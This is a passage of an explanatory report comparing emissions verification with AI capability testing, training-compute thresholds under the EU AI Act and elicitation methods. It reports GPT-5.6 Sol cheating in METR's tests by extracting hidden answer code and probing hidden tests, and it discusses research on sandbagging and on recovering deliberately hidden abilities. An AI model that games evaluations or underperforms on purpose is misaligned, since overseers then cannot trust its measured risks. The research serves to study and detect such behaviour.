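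Errors that cancel out are also less of a problem in emissions trading than in AI testing. A cap limits total emissions, so an overestimate at one plant can make up for an underestimate at another. If testers underestimate the risk from one AI model and overestimate the risk from another, their average may be accurate, but the first model is still released without the safeguards it needs.

### A check that needed no cooperation

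Both US agencies depend on plants to run instruments or fill in forms. Atmospheric scientists have shown that they can sometimes measure emissions without either.

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make foam, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out production of it and similar gases by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that too much CFC-11 was still reaching the air.

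CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years in the atmosphere on average, so the amount there would fall by about 1.7% a year if emissions stopped. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by 0.85% a year, because old foam was still leaking the gas. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only 0.4% a year. Unless the atmosphere had started destroying the gas more slowly, somebody was releasing more of it.

Using a more detailed model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, from about 54,000 to 67,000. They found that changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for as much as half of the apparent increase, but when they simulated those changes with constant emissions, CFC-11 concentrations fell faster than they actually had. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which suggested a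 source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air with more CFC-11 had begun to contain more of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

Old foam was an unlikely source, because the share of its CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years. That left unreported new production. Rigby, one of the researchers, writes in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* that later data supported the result. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China.

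None of this required access to a factory's records. The slowdown began after 2012, but the first paper didn't come out until 2018. CFC-11 was also an unusually good target because legitimate new production should have been almost zero, so there was little legal production to mistake for a violation.

AI testing has no equivalent of sampling the air to check reported emissions. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but only in the form the developer sells, usually with safeguards switched on. Outsiders can't test a model that the developer keeps for its own staff. A successful cyberattack carried out with a model may reveal a dangerous capability, but only after someone has used it, and a capability that nobody has used may leave no trace.

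### Testing the model again

The obvious substitute is to have another evaluator repeat the developer's test. In the hypothetical hacking test, the model broke into 57 of 100 practice networks. An outsider could run the same model on the same networks with the same harness. This would catch a developer that had made up its score or left out failed runs. It would also give some idea of how much the score varies by chance, which could easily be 10 networks in either direction.

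But an outsider who uses the developer's harness has the same problem as the agencies whose figures for 898 power plants agreed because they had used the same fuel records. If the harness lacks a tool that real attackers have, both the developer's score and the outsider's will be too low.

An evaluator who builds new networks and a new harness gets closer to an independent measurement, but the evaluator's score no longer has to match the developer's. If the model breaks into 31 of the evaluator's 100 networks, the gap between the scores could mean that the developer exaggerated, that the evaluator used a worse harness, or that the evaluator's networks are harder. Both scores could be right, whereas a gap that size between emissions calculated from fuel and emissions measured at the stack would show that at least one figure was wrong.

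Evaluators can compare their conclusions instead. If the developer and an outsider both judge that a model falls short of a capability threshold, their agreement is useful support for that conclusion. Anthropic reported such agreement for Claude Opus 5.5 on the automation of AI research. But comparing conclusions is much coarser than comparing two tonnages, because two evaluators can reach the same conclusion from different results or from tests with the same flaw.

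If two evaluators disagree, a properly checked success normally counts for more than a failure, because they are trying to find the most that a model can do. If the model retrieves the hidden string from a difficult network in one evaluator's test but not in the other's, it can break into that network under at least some conditions, and the failed attempt doesn't disprove that. The evaluators therefore shouldn't split the difference between their results, as two plants exchanging gas would.

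### Predicting one score from the others

Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Evaluators can therefore predict a model's score before running a test and look more closely if the actual score is much lower.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how this could work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many tests into a single number for each model. It can't simply average the scores, because models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Instead, it estimates each model's capability together with the difficulty of each test and how steeply scores on that test rise as models improve:

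expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Exam designers use similar formulas to compare students who answered different questions.

Suppose the testers used earlier models to work out that the hacking test has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, and the new model's scores on other tests give it a capability of 150. (All these numbers are invented.) The formula predicts about 62 networks out of 100. The model first scored 38, which is too far below 62 for luck to be a good explanation, so the testers should look for a problem. In the original example, the problem was a weak harness, and fixing it raised the score to 57, which is close enough to the prediction.

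An emissions verifier does something similar when comparing a plant's coal use with the electricity it sold. The verifier can't calculate exactly how much coal the plant burned from its electricity sales. Testers likewise can't use the prediction to determine exactly how well the model can hack, but they can use it to decide where to investigate.

How much an evaluator can infer from an unexpectedly low score depends on what else could have caused it. If a developer removed virology papers from the training data, the model might really be worse at virology than its other scores suggest, and an evaluator who assumed the prediction was right would see a problem where there was none. Also, Epoch built its index to compare models' general abilities, which may be a poor guide to one narrow, dangerous skill.

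The more serious problem is that the prediction comes from other test results. If the testers had run every earlier model with the same weak harness, the test would have looked harder than it was. The prediction might have been 40 networks instead of 62, and a score of 38 would have raised no suspicion. A model that deliberately did badly on every test would lower its own estimated capability, and so the score the formula predicts.

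The slope and difficulty in Epoch's formula only describe how models have behaved so far, and no physical law requires new models to follow the same pattern. A new kind of model could depart from it even if nobody had made a mistake.

### Trials with people

Testers could also give people access to a model and see what they manage to do. For biological weapons, this addresses the question more directly than a written test does, because the fear is that a model might help an untrained person do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

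Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic material. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Those figures alone are only weak evidence that the AI didn't help, because few people succeeded in either group. Four of 77 succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. At the upper end, AI would have doubled the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant.

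The trial is good evidence that the models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects. It can't show how much the same models would have helped someone with laboratory experience. The models date from mid-2025, more than a year before Opus 5.5. Newer models might help more, and users may have learned to get better advice from them.

Even so, the trial checks whether novices can do the work with the model's help, which another written test wouldn't. A model can answer questions about cell culture correctly, and the person reading the answers can still contaminate the cells. If a model scores highly on written questions but novices using it still fail, the written test may measure the model's knowledge accurately while overstating how much the model helps them.

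A trial with people is the closest of the three candidates to a stack measurement because its errors have different sources from those of a written test. Its results can be wrong because groups are small, training is short or participants give up, rather than because questions leaked or answers were marked poorly. But a trial needs a laboratory and many volunteers, and it can only use safe substitutes for the most dangerous work. Developers couldn't easily run one for each new model, so a regulator would often have to apply an old model's results to a newer one.

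### When both tests miss the same thing

Two capability tests can agree because both are right or because both missed the same thing. Fuel records and stack measurements can also agree for either reason, but it is easier to see why their errors should differ. A weighbridge that reads low makes the fuel records wrong, but it doesn't cause the swirling gas that can distort a stack measurement. Two capability tests usually run the same model, even when their questions differ, and may use similar prompts and tools. If the model refuses to help, both scores fall. If neither group of testers has thought of a clever way to use the model, both tests will miss what it can do that way.

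Suppose each of two tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability that a model has. If their mistakes are unrelated, both tests miss it 4% of the time. Now suppose both tests use the same limited harness, which hides the ability from both in 10% of cases, and the rest of their mistakes are unrelated. Each test still misses the ability 20% of the time, but the chance that both miss it and give false reassurance nearly triples, to about 11%.

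In practice nobody knows these percentages. To work them out, testers would need models whose greatest abilities they already knew, just as plants check their CO2 sensors against bottled gas of known composition. For most dangerous capabilities, testers have no such standard, so like the engineers with the flow meters, they can only compare one imperfect method with another.

Ackerman and Sundquist thought that emissions monitoring needed "designed redundancy", which meant planning several independent estimates instead of hoping that existing data sets happened to differ. Evaluators of AI could do the same by having each group use a different method. For the hacking test, an outsider given the developer's harness would mostly repeat the developer's mistakes. It would be more useful for one group to build its own tools, another to predict the score from the model's other results, and a third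 to observe what human hackers can do with the model's help. If all three found little danger, their agreement would be stronger evidence than three runs of the same test, though they could still all be wrong.

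## What counting training compute can and cannot verify

Two capability tests can miss the same ability, so an alternative is to check the physical resources used in training. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and months of time, and these leave records that don't depend on how anyone tests the model. Christoph's permit scheme relies on these records.

Outsiders could check reasonably well how much compute was used in training, much as they check how much coal a plant burns. They can use chemistry to calculate CO2 emissions from the amount of coal burned, but nobody has a similar formula for calculating a model's capabilities from its training compute.

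### Two ways to count the operations

Developers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. One way to estimate the total starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations for each parameter and token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only those parameters count.

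The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do per second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models. Chips fall short of peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

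Suppose the invented hacking model has 200 billion parameters, all active, and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Training ran on 10,000 chips for 72 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H100, and counters on the chips recorded an average utilisation of 40%.

| Starting point | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion | 2.40 × 10^25 FLOP |
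| The hardware | 10,000 × 6,220,800 × 10^15 × 0.40 | 2.49 × 10^25 FLOP |

The totals differ by less than 4%. The gap can be nearly as small in real cases. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found a gap of about 6% between the short formula and a detailed count of the model's operations. The hardware and model methods also give similar totals when developers disclose all the inputs, but the totals can differ by up to a factor of two when researchers have to guess some of them.

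But the agreement in the table is a useful check only because the 40% utilisation figure came from the chips. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from training speed. They multiply the tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then divide by the chips' combined peak speed. For the invented model, that gives 38.6%. If the developer puts this figure into the hardware formula, the chips, the seconds and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The two totals then match exactly, even if the developer has misstated the number of tokens. The coal plant had the same problem when both of its formulas used the same laboratory analysis.

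An outsider who trusts only the number of chips, their speed and the number of days can still roughly estimate the training compute. If utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the total is between 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What EU law does with the total

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify models that need closer attention, and presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of July 2026, still has that figure. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the wider risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

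According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. It can submit arguments against the classification with the notification. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both ways of estimating compute and let developers use either, or another method. The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer should document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both estimates, because a false figure is harder to sustain when it has to fit two sets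 of records. They suggested treating a more than tenfold gap between the two as evidence of non-compliance, but a developer could halve its reported total without reaching that threshold.

The 30% margin is much wider than the ±1.5% that applies to the invented plant's coal, but an error in a compute estimate matters under the AI Act only if it puts a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In emissions trading, any error matters because operators must surrender an allowance for every tonne. The invented model would be over the threshold even if its true total were 30% below the first estimate. But a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true total of 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, without the estimate breaking the 30% limit.

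Developers also need to know which operations to count. The European Commission asks them to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, such as later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training text written by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computing for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

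Erben and colleagues would have left out synthetic data, partly because it is hard to tell which model generated it. Two honest developers who followed the two approaches could therefore report different totals from identical records, much as the two American agencies did when they treated biomass differently. A regulator can resolve such disagreements by choosing a rule, but has to update it as training methods change.

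### Physical traces of a training run

Nobody routinely checks the totals against anything physical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the approaches in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them. A US order requiring reports of large training runs and computing clusters lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025.

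Some of the evidence for such a check already exists, because cloud companies record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips. They use these records for billing and to keep their systems running. Ansari rated how ready this check and others are.

| What an outsider would examine | What it could reveal | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and network records | Chips used, hours and connections | Usable now | Privately owned data centres and runs split between cloud companies |
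| Patterns of chip and network activity | Whether the work was AI training | Usable now where everyone cooperates | Work that someone has disguised |
| Electricity use | Roughly how much hardware was running | Usable now for coarse detection | What the hardware was doing |
| Customers' identities | Who rents large amounts of compute | Needs some engineering and coordination | Customers who spread their purchases around |
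| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | The number of operations | Needs research | Chips without the counters |

Metering electricity is the closest equivalent here to a stack measurement, because a mistake in the token count doesn't affect the meter. Suppose each of the invented developer's chips, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The 10,000 chips then use 24,192 megawatt-hours over the 72 days. An inspector could work back from the meter readings to 720,000 chip-days, and a developer that had declared only 5,000 chips would have to explain the other 360,000.

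The building's power use might have a good explanation, since its computers could have been answering customers' questions or running climate simulations instead of training AI. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training. Software that identifies training from chip and network activity has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

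Chip purchases show who could carry out a large run. Governments could require sellers to report big orders and combine those reports with company announcements and satellite images of data centres. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. If a company could use that many chips on one run at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours, so its purchase records would give little idea of how many such runs it had completed in a year.

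Counters on the chips would be the most direct check. The H100 already has some, but its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a dishonest owner. One proposed design would put 10,000 small security circuits on each chip and take up less than 1% of its area. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop tamper-resistant controls, and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres. Ansari thinks tamper-proof hardware is unlikely, so inspectors should aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

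Geography and ownership limit what regulators can do with existing records. Erben and colleagues note that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help or the developer's consent to get records. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records as proof. This would work best when the cloud company is a separate business, just as an inspector can check a plant's own coal measurements against the supplier's invoices. If the developer owns the data centre, the records come from the company being inspected.

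All these checks are better at testing a declared training run than at finding an undeclared one. An inspector who knows the site, the dates and the number of chips can compare each with a record. Without a declaration, the inspector has to find the run first, just as an emissions inspector would have to find an unlisted boiler.

Erben and colleagues suggest using test scores to find such cases. If a model does much better than its declared compute would predict, regulators could investigate whether the developer under-reported it. This is a sensible way to choose whom to investigate, but a developer with unusually efficient methods would look the same as one that had lied. A regulator who uses scores to decide whether to believe the compute figure also can't treat that figure as independent confirmation of the scores.

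### The same compute can produce different abilities

Even if inspectors could confirm exactly how much compute was used to train the hypothetical model (2.4 × 10^25 FLOP), they would still have to find out whether it could break into a computer network.

More compute tends to make better models. It improves text prediction and is somewhat related to average performance across many tasks. But Erben and colleagues warn that it doesn't reliably predict performance on an individual task, and dangerous capabilities are often individual tasks. Much also depends on what a developer trains the model to do. In the European Commission's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text is probably a general-purpose model, but one trained with the same amount that can only transcribe speech isn't.

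The relationship between compute and performance also changes over time, as developers find better data, designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who compared 231 language models in 2024, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. A later estimate is a factor of about 6. For developers matching a level that someone else has already reached, estimates range from 16 to 60. These developers can copy known methods and train on the leaders' output, which probably explains some of the difference.

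If the invented model's abilities depended only on its training compute and these methods, another developer could match it a year later with much less:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed one year later |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 times | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16 times | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60 times | 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

Every figure in the table is below 10^25 operations, so a model could match the original and escape the presumption in the AI Act even if its training compute were reported accurately. The estimates also differ by a factor of 20 after one year, and Erben and colleagues point out that experiments to settle the matter at the scale of the largest models would be prohibitively expensive. By contrast, the factor for converting carbon to carbon dioxide, 3.664, stays the same from year to year.

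Ranking models by training compute can put even two models from the same developer in the wrong order of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute. OpenAI seems to have gained more from the later stages of training, when a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text is trained further on particular skills, such as reasoning. These stages can greatly improve specific abilities with a modest amount of compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on them.

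Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, creates a bigger gap. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute that trained the larger model. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 2 × 10^24 to train a smaller one to imitate it, including the compute used to generate the training examples. The smaller model's declared total would be a fiftieth of the larger model's, though the smaller model might have much of the larger one's ability.

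Training compute doesn't include the computing used to run a model after training. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have sold models that give better answers when they work on a problem for longer. A customer with a large budget may therefore get abilities from a model that a customer with a small budget doesn't, even though the model's training compute is the same.

### Using compute to choose which models to test

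Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. Erben and colleagues would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, then have evaluators find out what those models can do.

Used this way, compute is more like a coal plant's size category, which only determines how strict the monitoring has to be, than like the fuel the plant burns. A rough measure is good enough for this purpose. A developer can also estimate total compute before training starts, when capability tests are impossible because there is no model yet.

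Training compute ranks GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 wrongly, but this matters much less for a threshold than for a scheme that charges for each unit of compute. Both models probably used well over 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act's rule would have selected both for testing regardless of their order.

How well a training-compute threshold works depends on what the regulator wants to catch. If new dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest training runs, a threshold gives evaluators a good chance of seeing them early. That assumption has been reasonable so far, because developers have usually used efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to match existing ones with less compute. But a regulator that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability would have to keep lowering the threshold as training became more efficient, and would then have to deal with a growing number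 of harmless models too.

Erben and colleagues recommend moving the threshold the other way, to 10^26 FLOP, because they expect 10^25 to capture more models than regulators can examine properly. Their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25. Raising the threshold would let a small staff concentrate on the leading models. It would also exempt the invented model from the presumption, even though that model broke into 57 of 100 practice networks.

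The Commission could still classify the model by a separate decision, but it would need a reason to examine the model. The compute total wouldn't provide one, so the reason would probably have to come from a capability test.

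## How the result depends on the testers' effort

The score a regulator gets from a capability test depends partly on how hard the testers worked. In the invented hacking test, better elicitation raised the model's score from 38 networks to 57, and nobody knows how much another month of work would have added.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote poor instructions, left out a tool or stopped too early. The score of 57 out of 100 is therefore a lower bound on how many of the networks the model can break into.

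Weak elicitation can only make a model's score too low, and testers don't know by how much. A weighbridge can read too high or too low, but technicians can measure the error by putting known weights on it.

This also changes the incentives. An operator that skips its ash analysis has to surrender extra allowances, while a developer that skips elicitation gets a lower score, which makes its model look safer and may spare it the cost of new safeguards.

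A score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine, though. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several ways a score can be too high. For example, the model may have seen the questions in training, or it may exploit a flaw in the test to get credit without doing the task (reward hacking).

### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It doesn't test for anything dangerous, but it shows how much a harness can matter. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published results of both 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026.

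The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and it condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
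|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

On the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning cost nearly twice as much as the run at the maximum reasoning setting but scored a little over half as high. Requiring testers to spend a minimum amount therefore wouldn't have revealed what Astra could do.

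OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

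OpenAI investigated because the low score puzzled it. A developer has good reason to investigate when a well-known benchmark makes its product look weak, but less reason to investigate a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, because that score makes the product easier to release.

ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The adapter result matters more for safety, since an attacker would use those features too.

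Readers can easily confuse scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

### One set of runs, three results

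The testers' judgement can change a result even when the harness stays the same. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete in half of its attempts.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

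| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The first could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The last is probably too high, because copying an answer doesn't take the skill the task was meant to measure. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

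Something similar had happened with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so testers who worded these more carefully might have had fewer doubtful runs to classify.

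### More attempts, more proofs

Mathematical proofs avoid most of these disputes. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. There were no known solutions for a model to memorise, and a proof that passes the check is almost certainly correct.

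Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
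| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The budget, the harness and the number of attempts all changed at once, so the extra solutions can't show how much each change mattered, but the cost of individual attempts gives a clue. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in a footnote to *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's prices weren't public when the tests ran, so the harness charged it at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. The failed attempts in the main run actually spent $545 to $572 each. Astra failed on problem 548 in that run, then solved it in another attempt for $363. Lack of money can't explain that failure, so either luck or a change in the harness probably made the difference. The solution to problem 571 cost more than any of the failed attempts, so a bigger budget probably helped there.

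The mistake also shows that effort can be hard to measure. In the main run, Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but the harness recorded the cost as less than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the disproof. They also point out that Astra was shown the wrong remaining budget during its attempts and might have worked differently with the right figure.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run. (The smaller figure seems to be the planned cost, since 65 failed attempts at the real prices would have cost at least $35,000.)

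By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The solutions don't show what Astra could have done with more effort, but within two months they had made its September score of 3% an outdated guide to what AI in general could do with these problems.

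### What sixty failures prove

Suppose the hacking testers choose one well-defended practice network, and the model fails to break into it in 60 separate attempts. If the chance of success in each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, the testers can set this to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

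p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

They can then be 95% confident that the model succeeds in less than about 5% of attempts. (A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of failures.)

This bound applies only to the harness and budget the testers used. If they added a scanning tool and let the model keep notes, it might break in 18 times out of 60.

| Harness | Attempts | Successes | Plausible success rate |
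|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 0 | below 4.9% |
| Original | 600 | 0 | below 0.5% |
| With scanner and notes | 60 | 18 | roughly 20% to 43% |

The first bound was correct, and the original harness may still succeed less than 5% of the time. But that rate no longer matters, because an attacker would use the better harness. Running the original test ten times as long would only have measured the original harness's success rate more precisely, without showing what a better harness could do. At the coal plant, by contrast, taking more samples brings the laboratory's average closer to the carbon content of the coal.

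The Erdős results leave much more room for doubt than 60 failures do. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on 56 of the problems that Astra never solved, with two to five attempts on each. Five failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, and two failures with up to 78%. Across all 172 attempts, the average success rate was probably below 1.7%, but there could still be a few problems that Astra would often solve.

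An attack with a low success rate can still be practical. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. If each attempt on the practice network costs $20 and 4% succeed, a success costs $500 on average.

### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

Testers usually have no equivalent of the bottled gas that plants use to check their CO2 sensors, but researchers can make one by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. They train the model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, then test whether other people's methods can bring the ability back without the password.

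*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning, or further training, on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover a model's locked ability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. Without demonstrations, rewarding the model for good answers often recovered the ability too, but less reliably.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) compares several methods on eleven locked models that answer multiple-choice science questions. The measure is how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores each method closes. For example, if a model scores 90% with the password and 30% without it, a method that raises the locked score to 75% closes three-quarters of the gap.

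| Method | What it does | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples | Nearly all |
| Reference-grafting | Sets selected internal signals to the values they have when the model answers honestly | 94% to 101% |
| Deactivation | Sets those signals to zero | 26%, 34% and 93% on three of the models, and little on the largest |
| Noise injection | Makes random changes inside the model | Failed on every model |

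A tester who tried only noise injection would have concluded that these models couldn't do the task.

Le and colleagues also gradually moved the internal signals of one model from their locked values towards their unlocked ones. The model's accuracy stayed low until the signals had moved about 60% of the way, then rose sharply. A tester who went halfway would have seen no improvement and might have given up. A score can therefore stay flat just before it jumps, even though testers sometimes find it reassuring when extra effort stops raising a score.

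Failed methods can also improve. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues tested ways of changing a model's internal signals and reported that these changes didn't recover hidden abilities. Le and colleagues tried their own version on three models Hofstätter's team had released. It recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap, though the models hadn't changed. It failed against one kind of lock, called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing again at every step, so a fixed change doesn't last.

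A different approach gave more uneven results. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off a small share of attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text. They chose the heads whose connections weakened most when the model was underperforming. In all 16 comparisons, across four models, this recovered more of the ability than switching off heads at random, but the size of the gain varied by model.

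These experiments show that the choice of method can greatly affect the result, but their recovery rates may not apply to a real test. Reference-grafting needs examples of the model both hiding the ability and showing it, which testers may not have if they don't know whether the ability exists. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals of their own. And most real failures of elicitation come from a missing tool or a bad prompt rather than a lock.

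### Methane leaks

Emissions monitoring has a similar problem with methane that leaks from oil and gas sites. Fuel records don't cover gas that escapes through a faulty valve, so someone has to find the leak.

One research team used nearly a million aircraft measurements to estimate that US oil and gas sites in six regions released roughly three times as much methane as estimated from the national government inventory. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced at least half of these sites' methane, so an inspector who missed a few sites could miss most of the leakage.

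Timing also affects the result. Eos, a science news magazine, reports that many large sources are temporary, such as flares that have blown out, so two surveys of the same area can find different amounts. Suppose a flare is out for 10% of the year and releases a tonne of methane an hour during that time, or 876 tonnes a year. A single flight would most likely find nothing. If it passed while the flare was out and the team assumed the leak was constant, the team would estimate 8,760 tonnes a year.

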